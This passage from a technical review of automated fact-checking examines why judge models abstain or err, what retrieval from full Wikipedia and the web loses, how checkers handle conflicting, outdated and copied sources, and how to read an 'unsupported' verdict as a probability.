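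In 15 of the 33 cases, the judge itself abstained. In the other 18, the judge gave a different answer and the program changed it to "not enough information", because the answer had failed one of four validation rules:

- A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the judge has marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A "supported" verdict also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers the whole claim.
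- The judge must report a conflict if it has marked passages on both sides, and may not report one otherwise.
- If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", the model must check in a second call that the passages establish who said what and when.

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The packet included the sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage for this verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

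| Source of the abstention | What happened | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | It would not infer that one property rules out another, for example that a science-fiction film is not a horror film | 5 |
| Judge | It did not resolve an odd phrase, such as "started living" for "was born" | 2 |
| Judge | It did not accept a claim's satirical or fabricated origin as a refutation | 4 |
| Judge | It did not take a step such as working out a percentage from two counts | 4 |
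| Rules | The verdict contradicted the judge's own reasoning | 5 |
| Rules | The verdict was correct, but the judge had marked no passage as pointing the same way | 3 |
| Rules | The check on who said what blocked the verdict | 8 |
| Rules | The judge reported a conflict without clear passages on both sides | 2 |

The split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies. The finer categories are less certain, because Anthropic's model Claude proposed them and no independent reader confirmed them.

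Some of the judge's abstentions are defensible. A film can be both science fiction and horror, so a passage that mentions only science fiction does not strictly refute a claim that the film is horror. The annotators counted it as a refutation, but the judge abstained. Clearer instructions about which inferences are allowed might bring their verdicts closer together, but a larger source would not.

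The check on who said what was the most harmful rule. It changed ten verdicts across all 293 claims, seven of which had been correct. The program applied it to the claim that 35% of revenue goes to states in Nigeria because it mistook "states" for a verb. Without any of the rules, the judge would have got 71 AVeriTeC claims right instead of 65.

Switching the rules off would have fixed only ten of the 18 cases, those in which the judge's original verdict was correct. The rules also changed five wrong verdicts on other claims into correct abstentions, so across the three collections they reduced the number of correct verdicts by a net five.

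How much these abstentions matter depends on the labels a checker uses. The annotators had labelled 7 of the 33 claims as supported and 26 as refuted. A checker with two labels would have called the 26 refuted claims "unsupported" anyway, so only the 7 supported claims would have wrongly failed. A checker that is supposed to report refuted claims separately would also have missed the 26 refutations, even though it had the evidence for them.

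### Where the loss came from in the full Wikipedia

With the full stores, some of the evidence no longer reached the judge. The table shows how many claims had complete evidence at each stage. For AVeriTeC's full stores, "complete" means at least one passage from every web page the annotators cited, even if it is not the right passage.

| Stage | FEVER, small | FEVER, full | FEVER 2.0, small | FEVER 2.0, full | AVeriTeC, small | AVeriTeC, full |
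|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with evidence to trace | 66 | 66 | 62 | 62 | 100 | 99 |
| In the store | 66 | 66 | 62 | 62 | 100 | 39 |
| Among the candidates | 66 | 54 | 62 | 57 | 100 | 9 |
| In the packet | 65 | 54 | 62 | 55 | 99 | 6 |

The number of complete packets fell from 127 with one Wikipedia collection to 109 with the other, but the judge was right about 101 of the 128 claims with each. It may have found the answer in passages that the annotators had not listed, since a fact often appears on several Wikipedia pages.

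Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from claims that the annotators had labelled "not enough information". The judge classified 49 of these 65 claims correctly with the small stores, but only 14 with the full Wikipedia. In 48 of the 51 errors with the full Wikipedia, it answered "supported" or "refuted", and the other three were technical failures.

This might mean that the judge was overconfident and inferred more from passages on the right subject than they supported. Or the labels may have depended on which pages the annotators looked at. A claim without evidence on those pages may have had evidence elsewhere in the encyclopedia, as happened with Zamfir Arbore's newspaper.

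FEVER's rules count against the second explanation. Its annotators were supposed to judge whether Wikipedia as a whole settled a claim, and they could search beyond the pages they were first shown. The full store is a copy of the same Wikipedia, so the labels should still hold. But the annotators could not thoroughly search 5.4 million pages for each claim.

The results from the small stores are more direct evidence of overconfidence. For 39 of the 65 claims, the small store contained nothing on the subject, and the judge was right about 38 of them. For the other 26, it contained sentences that annotators had picked out for a closely related claim, and the judge was right about only 11. Pages the annotators had overlooked can't explain those errors, because the small stores didn't contain any. The judge seems to abstain much less reliably when the evidence is close to the claim than when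 it is about something else.

Overconfidence probably explains part of the loss with the full Wikipedia, but how much is unknown because Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified the 48 verdicts. Someone could find out by reading those passages. The checker is better than its score suggests if they justify the verdicts, but if they don't, the larger source has led it to accept or reject claims without good grounds.

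The pattern also appears in claims that were not used in development. Of 714 such claims from the two Wikipedia collections, 238 were labelled "not enough information", and the same procedure was right about 67 of them.

### Missing web pages in AVeriTeC

Retrieval failed most clearly in the AVeriTeC collection. For 60 of the 99 claims with cited pages, at least one cited page was missing from the archive, which is a coverage gap. For the other 39, the archive had every cited page, but the complete set reached the packet for only six. Most of the other 33 were retrieval misses.

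Adding the missing pages might not have helped much. The judge was right about 23 of the 60 claims with a missing page (38%) and 13 of the 39 with every page present (33%). A page in the archive helps little if the retriever seldom finds it among an average of 550,000 passages per claim.

The small and full stores differed in content as well as size. The small stores contained the annotators' own answers, written with knowledge of the verdict, and these could state a fact-checker's conclusion outright. The full stores contained ordinary page text, so the judge had to work out the answer itself. The fall from 65% to 36% therefore reflects both the difficulty of finding evidence in a larger store and the difficulty of interpreting it.

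### Ten judges with the same packets

A stronger judge might make fewer of these errors. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same packets from small stores to ten open models with between 9 billion and 122 billion parameters. The claims included 215 labeled "supported" or "refuted".

All ten judges ended with "not enough information" on some of these 215 claims, between 17 and 82 times each. The 9-billion-parameter model from the main test did so least often, with 17, while its larger relatives, with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters, did so 37 and 28 times. Fewer abstentions do not necessarily mean better judgement, since a judge can avoid abstaining by guessing. No model was the most accurate on all three collections.

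At least seven of the ten judges abstained on the same 26 claims, while none abstained on 76 others, which suggests that something about the claims, the packets or the labels caused many of the abstentions. The packets came from small stores, so most were probably complete. But Pavlíček and colleagues did not trace the evidence in them, and the comparison can't show that the judges had everything they needed.

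Most of the abstentions, 391 out of 476, came from the judges themselves. The effect of the validation rules ranged from 4 more correct verdicts for one model to 15 fewer for another. These rules did not include the check on who said what. The worst-affected model often called a claim supported but also reported that the evidence covered too little of it, so the coverage rule alone changed 15 of its verdicts.

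### People and software reading the same search results

The traces compare the judge's verdicts with labels that annotators had assigned earlier, using evidence they found themselves. In their audit, Amatya and colleagues compared people and software more directly, because both read the same search results.

Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims from their tests of training methods, of which 200 came from biographies and 100 from answers to other factual questions. They saw each claim, the sentences around it and up to ten search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They were not allowed to use their own knowledge or run further searches. They labelled each claim as supported, not supported or impossible to judge from the evidence. The last two labels counted as unsupported, as they do in VeriScore.

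The two readers gave the same answer on 203 claims. As mentioned earlier, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and 65% of its rejections. Together with the overall agreement of 84%, these rates imply that VeriScore accepted about 122 of the claims and rejected about 81. Both readers found support in the results for about 28 of the rejected claims, and did not find it for about 4 of the accepted ones.

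The audit shows that VeriScore often rejected claims when the support was already in its packet. It measures the judge's errors, not the truth of the claims. A rejected claim that the readers also found unsupported may still be true if the search missed the page that confirms it, and a claim they found supported may be false if a web page repeats the mistake.

If the audit's error rates applied to all of the untrained model's biographies, correcting for them would raise the number of claims supported by web search from 12.0 to about 17 per biography, and pooled precision from 43% to about 62%. These estimates are rough because the audit deliberately included many irrelevant claims and left out those on which the two readers disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The readers agreed on only 78% of the 261 claims they both labelled.

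The judge wrongly accepted claims far more often with Wikipedia than with search results. On 142 claims where the readers agreed about the Wikipedia passages, they confirmed 76% of the judge's acceptances and 78% of its rejections. Changing the source seems to have affected both what evidence the judge had and how well it read that evidence.

### Reading the full page

Song and colleagues checked by hand whether reading full pages, instead of the short extracts the judge sees, would settle the 15 inconclusive claims described earlier. The full pages confirmed only the claim about Google Angular. Two claims were too vague to check, including one about an unnamed group of archaeologists who dug up Roman weapons near the Colosseum on a summer afternoon.

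Google searches for the remaining 12 produced only the weak contradiction about batteries. According to the article found, reactions drive the current during discharge. This contradicts the claim that the reactions slow down "as a battery discharges" only if that phrase refers to the moment when discharging begins.

The follow-up confirmed only one claim in 15, which is little for the effort, though with so few claims the true rate could be as high as about a third. It also can't be used to measure any gain in accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the unresolved claims were true.

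Some claims are hard to settle from a single page. GPT-4o wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results did not mention stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. In another answer, GPT-4o wrote that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a changing world. A reader would have to infer this from many documents, and two careful readers might still disagree.

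In the ElementCheck test, too, giving the judge full pages did not help it recognise more of the supported sentences.

### Searching again

Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with several procedures that let the model search again. In the simplest, which they call a gate, the model decides whether the packet is sufficient and, if not, writes another query. With a question ledger, the model first writes up to three questions about the claim, searches for each, and then follows up on those that remain open. An agent chooses its own searches, up to six, and decides which passages to read and pass on.

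The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a single search, using the full stores. Each procedure ran twice. In the second run, the server kept one copy of the model loaded throughout, which reduced random variation. The last row shows the change from repeating the single search.

| Procedure | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 2.3 to 2.7 | +3.0, then +1.0 | −1.1, then +4.3 | −2.0, then +1.0 |
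| Question ledger | 4.6 | +1.0, then 0.0 | 0.0, then −2.2 | +1.0, then +4.0 |
| Agent | 7.7 to 10.9 | +4.0, then +6.0 | −5.4, then −3.2 | +6.0, then +7.0 |
| Single search, repeated | about 1 | +4.0 | −5.4 | +2.0 |

Most of the changes are no larger than those from repeating the same search. In that repeat, the judge received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims and still changed its verdict on 32. The gate's 4.3-point gain on FEVER 2.0 is the only statistically significant one, and it is far smaller than the 17 points lost with the larger store.

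The single search failed to deliver complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims even though the full store contained it, so a second search could have found more. But the gate and the ledger completed the evidence for at most three more claims in each collection. The agent delivered complete evidence for 85 claims, compared with 109 for the single search, partly because it left some of the right passages it had found out of the packet.

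The agent's gains on AVeriTeC are the most encouraging result for repeated search, but they are uncertain. On the 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than a single search and made almost nine model calls per claim. The main test had only about 100 claims in each collection, so it could have missed a gain of several points. The agent also used the 9-billion-parameter model for every search decision, and a larger model might write better queries.

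These results are consistent with ElementCheck, where the judge recognised fewer of the supported sentences after a second search, making false "unsupported" verdicts more common. Average accuracy still clearly rose, but only because the judge recognised more of the unsupported sentences.

### Searching only when the judge is unsure

*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) describes a checker that uses web search more selectively. It starts with a claim and one document, such as the abstract of a medical paper. A language model splits the claim into short facts, and the program picks the part of the document closest to each. A smaller model, MiniCheck-7B, then estimates the probability that this text supports the fact.

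A fact counts as supported if the probability is at least 0.80 and as refuted if it is 0.25 or less. The system searches the web only for facts in between, using approved sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization. MiniCheck-7B then computes a new probability from the old and new evidence together. Another language model combines the results into a verdict on the whole claim. If the web evidence contradicts the original document, the system answers "not enough information".

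On 300 biomedical claims, web search raised the F₁ score from 62.0 to 66.7. Splitting claims into facts helped slightly more, since the score was 60.3 without it. The complete system scored 6.0 points higher than MiniCheck did on whole sentences. Vinod and Erk describe the 4.7 points from web search as a further gain in their introduction, but according to the published scores, the 6.0 points already include them.

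The complete system also recognised 62.1% of supported climate claims, compared with 55.0% for MiniCheck alone. It still missed more than a third, and the figures do not show how much of the gain came from searching.

A gain of 4.7 points on 300 claims is promising but uncertain, since Vinod and Erk give no margin of error. Under the thresholds, the system also calls a fact "refuted" without searching the web when its probability of support is low, whether the text contradicts the fact or never mentions it. A true fact that the document leaves out can therefore get a probability of 0.10 and fail without a search, although a wider source could help with this kind of fact.

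### Repairing the judge's answers

Other remedies keep the same search but change what happens after the judge reads the evidence. In the five cases like the one about Labor Day, the judge assessed the passages correctly but gave the wrong verdict. The program would have gotten all five right if it had based its verdict on those assessments instead of abstaining.

The same contradiction appeared in 27 verdicts by eight of the ten judges. Taking the label from the passage assessments would have corrected 19 of those verdicts. This fix needs no further evidence or model calls. Pavlíček and colleagues calculated its effect from saved replies, so its value on new claims is still unknown.

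## Conflicting, outdated and copied sources

Basing the verdict on the judge's assessment of each passage works well when the passages agree. But passages sometimes contradict each other, and even those that agree may be out of date or all repeat the same mistake. Searching more widely does not solve this, because a checker that reads more pages is more likely to find two that disagree.

### One title and two dates

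François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the French title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, found a Wikipedia table that dates the title to 1492. He was born that year, which may explain the error. If one language model gives the date as 1515, another gives it as 1492, and a checker's source contains both dates, the verdicts depend on the checker's rule for conflicting evidence.

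| Rule | "The title dates from 1515" | "The title dates from 1492" |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first passage that settles the claim | Supported or refuted, depending on which page comes first | Supported or refuted, depending on which page comes first |
| One contradiction blocks support | Not supported | Not supported |
| Mixed evidence is inconclusive | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
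| Conflict has its own label | Conflicting | Conflicting |
| The better source wins | Supported, if the judge trusts the right page | Refuted, if the judge trusts the right page |

Fact-checking research usually assumes that the source is consistent, as Min and colleagues do for their score, so checkers can stop early. If a checker stops early, two runs of it could support both dates.

Semnani and colleagues call a fact inconsistent if anything else in Wikipedia contradicts it. They use this definition to find passages for editors to review. Using it to decide verdicts would be cautious, but a single error in a table could remove support from a true statement.

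VeriScore treats claims with mixed evidence as inconclusive, then merges that label into "unsupported". The judge that Pavlíček and colleagues tested can report a conflict, but their two Wikipedia collections have no label for one, so the program records "not enough information". In both cases, the reader cannot tell from the verdict that the sources disagree.

AVeriTeC and OpenFC each have a separate label for conflicting evidence. Wang, Qiu and colleagues reserve OpenFC's label for cases where credible, relevant evidence points both ways and the judge has no sufficient basis for choosing. A judge with a good reason to prefer one page should therefore still choose, and needs such a reason to decide between the two dates. A ranking of websites would not provide one, because both pages are on Wikipedia. The judge would have to compare the pages' references or find a history of the French peerage.

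AVeriTeC's label also covers cherry-picking, which need not involve any contradiction. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, give the example of the American politician Morgan Griffith, who said in November 2020 that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The evidence shows that emissions fell from 7,371 million tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, about 12%, and that carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. These figures can all be correct. The annotators object to what the claim leaves out, so a program that looks for contradictory pages would not find any.

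### Contradictions within Wikipedia

To estimate how often Wikipedia contradicts itself, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. Their program, CLAIRE, uses a language model to search the encyclopedia repeatedly for passages that contradict a given fact. It flagged 44 of the 700 facts, and people confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample (±1.7 points at 99% confidence). The true rate is probably higher because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

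One of two contradictory facts may well be right, as with the year 1515, so this figure is not an error rate. The contradictions are also unevenly spread. They affected 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia's text and tables. An annotator who happened to use another article could have labelled these claims "refuted". A checker can therefore lose points for a verdict that its source justifies.

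Semnani and colleagues then built a larger collection from articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. They selected facts that looked doubtful, so the rate of 331 contradictions in 955 facts can't be generalized to Wikipedia as a whole, but the collection does show what kinds of contradiction occur. More than half of the contradictions (54.7%) concern numbers, and 23.0% of all the contradictions are numbers that differ by just one, often years in historical articles. The disagreement over whether Tim Fischer became ambassador in 2008 or 2009 is of this kind. A checker needs a policy on such differences, since rejecting every claim that is one year off from its source will also reject some correct claims.

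Min and colleagues' checker avoids most of these conflicts by using only the subject's own page. If that page has the wrong date, the checker will mark that date as supported, even if another article gives a different one. Searching the whole encyclopedia could expose the error, but more verdicts would then depend on the conflict rule.

People also find it hard to locate the conflicting page. When eight experienced editors looked for contradictions in articles known to contain several, they found 64.7% more per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines, chatbots or any other tools they chose.

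### Judges that pick a side

The second AVeriTeC shared task, a 2025 competition, tested seven fact-checking systems on 1,000 claims from 2024. Each system had to use freely available models, run on a single graphics card and take no more than a minute per claim on average. According to Akhtar and colleagues, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. The average score was 0.02 for claims with conflicting evidence, compared with 0.22 for supported claims and 0.28 for refuted ones.

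These scores are low partly because a correct verdict counted only if the system had also retrieved at least about half of the reference evidence. Only 17 of the claims (1.7%) were labelled as conflicting, so the two best systems' score of 0.06 corresponds to about one claim each.

A smaller test looked at how the systems judged the evidence they had retrieved, separately from how well they searched. People, most of them from the competing teams, read that evidence and gave their own verdicts. Where they judged the evidence to be conflicting, the systems had answered "refuted" in 65% of cases, "supported" in 24% and "conflicting" in 6%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 17 cases, but they suggest that the systems usually chose "refuted" or "supported" even when they had retrieved conflicting evidence.

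The competition gave them little reason to do otherwise. Because 71.9% of the claims were refuted, a system gained by favouring that answer, and some teams dropped the two rare labels altogether. One team assigned those labels using only a measure of how close the retrieved texts were in meaning, and scored zero on both. Such a measure is a poor guide to conflict, because "created in 1515" and "created in 1492" contradict each other despite being nearly the same sentence.

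Larger models do not remove the difficulty. In the 2024 competition, where many teams used GPT-4o, most of the top systems also did much better on supported and refuted claims than on the other two kinds, as *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports. *WikiContradict* (2024) gave language models 253 contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged, together with the conflicting passages, and found that the models often failed to identify or handle them. (Editors have since resolved many of the contradictions, as Semnani and colleagues note, so anyone reusing the collection with a current copy of Wikipedia would find some of its labels out of date.)

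Training can help systems recognise conflicting claims, at least on familiar material. The table shows the share of these claims that three systems recognised in tests by Wang, Qiu and colleagues. The figures in brackets show how many of each system's "conflicting" verdicts were correct. All three systems could search the web, and OpenFC is the trained version of Qwen3-8B.

| Collection | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B, untrained | OpenFC |
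|---|---|---|---|
| QuanTemp++ (used in training) | 9.3% (48.6%) | 30.8% (31.2%) | 67.7% (86.3%) |
| AVeriTeC (used in training) | 3.5% (3.2%) | 21.3% (11.1%) | 26.3% (26.4%) |
| ClaimPlus (new) | 15.4% (100%) | 32.3% (39.6%) | 17.8% (80.2%) |
| Climate-FEVER (new) | 1.3% (9.4%) | 32.0% (12.9%) | 12.3% (23.5%) |

OpenFC's large gain on QuanTemp++ probably reflects its training data, since 1,523 of the 1,717 conflicting claims in the second stage of training came from that collection. On the two new collections, the trained model was right more often than the untrained one when it reported a conflict, but it missed more conflicts. When these two measures are combined into one score, the untrained model does better on both collections.

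Some of the difference may come from the labels. Wang, Qiu and colleagues treat "conflicting", "disputed" and "misleading" as one category, but ClaimPlus uses "misleading" for claims that need more context. Sources may agree completely about such claims. The figures are also approximate. AVeriTeC's development set has 38 conflicting claims, and 3.5% of 38 is not a whole number.

The opposite mistake, reporting a conflict that isn't there, becomes more likely as the judge reads more passages. Suppose a judge wrongly sees a contradiction in 2% of harmless passages. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 passages is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A rule that lets one contradiction block support would then reject about a third of the true claims.

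Semnani and colleagues tested such a rule using a model that judged 20 retrieved passages one at a time. It classified 67.0% of facts correctly in a test where calling every fact consistent would have scored 59.0%. CLAIRE did little better, with 69.3%. The systems often confused people or things with the same name. They also classified rounded numbers and differences of opinion as contradictions, and compared statements about different periods when the fact had no date.

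### Old copies and date limits

Finland joined NATO on 4 April 2023, three days after the date of Min and colleagues' Wikipedia snapshot, and Sweden became the 32nd member on 7 March 2024. The table shows the verdicts a flawless judge would give four claims written in June 2025 if it checked them against that snapshot, assuming the snapshot's pages were up to date on 1 April 2023.

| Claim written in June 2025 | True? | Verdict from the snapshot |
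|---|---|---|
| Finland is a member of NATO | Yes | Refuted |
| NATO has 32 members | Yes | Refuted |
| NATO has 30 members | No | Supported |
| NATO had 30 members on 1 April 2023 | Yes | Supported |

The snapshot contradicts the first two claims, so a checker will mark them refuted even if it has a separate label for insufficient evidence. The third is more worrying in practice, because a language model with old training data is likely to write that NATO has 30 members, and an equally old snapshot will support it. Only the claim that names a date gets the right verdict for a reason that doesn't change over time. Splitting a text into atomic claims can lose that date if it is in one sentence and the number is in the next.

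A newer copy reduces the problem but may not end it, because editors update pages at different times. After an enlargement, the main article may give the new total while a minor one still gives the old. Both pages were correct when written, and the sensible rule is to prefer the later information. A judge can apply that rule only if it has the date of each statement's last revision, which a short passage seldom includes.

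When checking past claims, researchers often limit the evidence by date. AVeriTeC uses only evidence that was available before the claim was made. The question then becomes whether the evidence at the time supported the claim, rather than whether the claim is true. These questions can have different answers, for instance when a statistics office later revises a figure that a politician had quoted correctly.

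Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, tested checkers on the live web under such a limit. From 300 claims that fact-checkers had examined since November 2023, they kept the 199 with a clear release date and told the search engine to return only pages from before that date. DEFAME, an existing checker, got 40% to 56% of the verdicts right with three language models. With the same models on AVeriTeC, which has a fixed store of documents, it got 67% to 71% right.

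The date limit may explain little of that gap, since the claims and their labels also differ and some of the web claims include images. Researchers would have to run one checker on the same claims with and without the limit to measure the limit's effect, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang, Qiu and colleagues did. OpenFC also rejects undated pages, so it can discard an official record that would have settled the claim.

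Limiting search results does not affect what a model learned in training. Chen and colleagues chose claims from after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data end, so that the answers could not be in those data. A newer model may have been trained on the published fact-checks of those claims.

### Ten pages that copy one error

Suppose a judge finds ten pages that all give 1492 as the date of the Châtellerault title. If ten historians had each consulted the archives, this would be strong evidence. If nine of the pages had copied the tenth, it would be no stronger than that one page. The difference can be expressed as a ratio:

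L = P(the page gives this date, if the date is right) / P(the page gives this date, if it is wrong)

The higher L is, the more the page should raise a reader's confidence. Suppose only two dates are in circulation and a page based on its own research gives the right one 90% of the time. Then L is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A reader who started with even odds should be 90% confident in the date after reading one such page and about 99% confident after a second, independent page gives the same date, because the odds become 9 × 9, or 81 to 1. A page that copies the first gives the same date whether that date is right or wrong, so its L is 1 and the reader should stay at 90% however many copies turn up.

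Copies matter even more when sources conflict. If one page gives 1492, two others copy it, and an independent page gives 1515, the odds between the two dates are even. A judge that treats all four pages as independent will put the odds at 81 to 1 in favour of 1492.

VeriScore's judge reads short search extracts, which rarely show where a page got its information. Copies also take the place of other sources in the search results. If eight of ten results repeat one press release, the judge sees at most three independent sources.

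Wang, Qiu and colleagues measured how much new information each round of search results added. They scored each extract's similarity to the closest match from earlier rounds, where 1 means identical. In searches for QuanTemp++ claims, this similarity averaged about 0.85 for OpenFC and between 0.84 and 0.89 for the other systems. Independent reports of the same event would also resemble each other, so these figures do not measure copying. But they show that a long list of results can contain much less evidence than its length suggests.

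### When the search finds the answer sheet

Many test claims come from articles by professional fact-checkers, and a checker whose search returns the original article can repeat its conclusion. That may satisfy a reader who only wants to know whether a rumour is true, but it doesn't test how the checker would handle a claim that nobody has examined yet.

According to Pavlíček and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Glockner and colleagues argued that realistic evidence must not reveal the fact-check itself, and found such leaks for most of the misinformation claims in a collection with evidence from the web.

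A date limit removes much of the leakage, because the fact-check usually appears after the claim. It fails when an old rumour returns, since an article debunking the earlier version may be years old. OpenFC's block on fact-checking sites helps in such cases. It also covers any address containing a phrase such as "/fact-check", which excludes a newspaper's fact-checking section but not its other pages. An ordinary news story that reports a fact-checker's verdict can still get through.

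Leaks are also a form of copying. If a fact-checking agency publishes a verdict and five newspapers repeat it, the judge may count one investigation as six confirmations. If the agency made a mistake, both the test's label and the evidence may contain it, so a checker that repeats the mistake will be scored as correct.

### Machine-written evidence

Language models now write encyclopedias, such as LLMpedia and Grokipedia. A checker that accepted Grokipedia as evidence would treat every claim in it as confirmed, including those that Saeed and Razniewski's judge could not confirm from Wikipedia.

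The greatest danger is a loop in which a model's output becomes evidence for its own claims. Suppose a model writes an article that wrongly gives an engineer's birth year as 1952, and a website publishes it. Later, the same model gives that year in answer to a question. A checker searches the web, finds the article and marks the claim as supported. The page would have matched the model's answer whether the year was right or wrong, so L is close to 1 and the page adds almost no evidence. The judge cannot detect this if the page looks like any other encyclopedia article.

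Two models that learned from the same faulty web page can make the same mistake even if no one has copied anything. Obscure subjects are most at risk, because few other pages exist to contradict the error.

Vu and colleagues came close to such a loop when they checked GPT-4's biographies with the help of background material that GPT-4 also wrote. This worked well in Spanish, so machine-written evidence can be useful. It can combine facts that a retriever would miss. But most of GPT-4's Spanish claims were true, so there were few false claims that its own material could have wrongly supported.

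A list of approved websites offers some protection, but how much depends on how it treats unlisted sites. LLMpedia's rules accept unlisted .org sites, so a new machine-written encyclopedia with a .org address could pass.

### Rules for judging sources

Professional fact-checkers have rules for many of these problems. Chen and colleagues turned the published guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse into ten short reference files for a language model. One file ranks sources in four tiers of reliability and explains how to treat denials, expert opinions and earlier fact-checks. Another explains how to tell whether sources are independent and what to do when they conflict. Others cover topics such as search queries, numbers and quotations. At each step, the model selects files by relevance.

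Chen and colleagues added the files to DEFAME and called the result SkillCheck. The table shows the share of correct verdicts before and after.

| Model | AVeriTeC, fixed documents | Recent claims, live web with date limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% → 74.8% | 54.5% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.4% → 74.2% | 39.7% → 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.9% → 69.1% | 56.4% → 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% → 76.9% | Not tested |

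Accuracy rose in all seven comparisons, although Qwen's gain on AVeriTeC was not statistically significant. The extra reading raised the cost of running GPT-4o from 1.1 to 7 cents per claim.

Chen and colleagues never tested the two files of rules about sources alone, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from them. Using the guidelines only during the search raised accuracy on AVeriTeC by 3.0 points with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, more than half of the total gain, but better queries could explain much of that. Giving the models the agency's original documents, which contain the same principles in a less usable form, added only 0.4 and 1.2 points.

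In one case, the guidelines removed a false conflict over the claim that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. DEFAME found an order encouraging vaccination and a document about compulsory vaccination in the armed forces, and answered "conflicting". But the two texts concerned different groups. With the guidelines, the model searched for who had authority over vaccination, found that state and local governments mainly held it, and correctly answered "refuted".

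In another, they made the checker too strict. AVeriTeC labels as supported the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas in 2020. DEFAME accepted the claim, citing estimates of 53% to 54% from World Bank and United Nations data. (If one of these bodies takes its figures from the other, they count as one source.) SkillCheck found an estimate of 53.52% for 2022 and a speech of 1 October 2020 in which President Buhari gave the 52% figure without any data. It answered "not enough information". The model had good reason not to count the speech as confirmation, since the claim may have come from it. But 53.52% in 2022 fits well with 52% two years earlier, and a less demanding reader would have accepted the claim.

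## When a lack of support is evidence that a claim is false

SkillCheck returned "not enough information" on a figure for Nigeria's urban population that was probably close to the truth. A reader who gets this verdict, or "unsupported", will often want to know how likely the claim is to be false. That depends heavily on how often true claims fail the same check.

### From a failed check to a probability

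Three quantities are enough to work it out:

- p, the share of a text's claims that are true
- c, the chance that the checker finds a true claim supported (a probability here, not the claim itself)
- f, the chance that the checker wrongly finds a false claim supported

Of all the claims in the text, a share of (1 − p)(1 − f) are false and fail the check, and a share of p(1 − c) are true and fail it. Dividing the false failures by all the failures gives:

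P(false | unsupported) = (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c)]

Suppose a text contains 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true (p = 0.8), and the checker accepts 3% of false claims (f = 0.03). The table compares a good source with a poor one.

| | c = 0.95 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that pass | 760 | 320 |
| False claims that pass | 6 | 6 |
| True claims that fail | 40 | 480 |
| False claims that fail | 194 | 194 |
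| Score | 77% | 33% |
| Probability that an unsupported claim is false | 0.83 | 0.29 |

These numbers are illustrative, and researchers rarely measure c. But with the same text in both columns, an "unsupported" claim is probably false in one and probably true in the other.

You can't tell from the score alone which case applies. A text can also score 33% against the good source if only 32% of its claims are true. An unsupported claim in that text would be false with probability 0.98.

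Before the check, the odds that a claim in the example was false were 1 to 4. A failed check multiplies these odds by (1 − f)/(1 − c), which is about 19 with the good source and 1.6 with the poor one. A failed check is evidence against a claim whenever c is larger than f, but that evidence may be very weak.

An unsupported claim is more likely to be false than true only if c is above 1 − (1 − p)(1 − f)/p. For the example text, c must be above 76%. If 95% of the claims were true, c would have to be above about 95%. The more accurate a model is, the higher c must be for an unsupported claim to be more likely false than true.

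Coverage gaps, retrieval misses and errors by the judge all lower c, the share of true claims that are marked as supported. If the source covers 90% of the true claims, the retriever finds the passage for 80% of those, and the judge accepts 80% of the claims with a retrieved passage, c is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58.

The value of f matters less here. In a *JuryProbe* (2026) test, a panel of language models given a reference text accepted all 300 correct claims and 42 of 300 claims with a false addition that the reference did not mention, so f was 0.14. Using that value in the example changes 0.83 to 0.81 and 0.29 to 0.26.

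### Estimates from real texts

We can estimate all three quantities from Vu and colleagues' results for Gemini's Arabic biographies, if we treat their annotators' verdicts from the whole internet as the truth. About 69% of the claims were true. The subject's Wikipedia page supported about 74% of the true claims (c) and about 15% of the false ones (f), so an unsupported claim was false about 60% of the time. With Google, c rose to 88% and f to 37%, and an unsupported claim was false about 70% of the time.

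A web search by Min and colleagues shows how much p matters. They checked 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and confirmed only three, so about nine in ten were false if none of the others was true. Wikipedia supported 16% of ChatGPT's claims about the least famous people. If one in ten of the rest were also true, about 24% of all these claims were true and Wikipedia supported two thirds of those, so c was not especially high. An unsupported claim was likely to be false because most of the claims were false to begin with. If 95% of the claims had been true and c had stayed the same, only about 13% of the unsupported ones would have been false.

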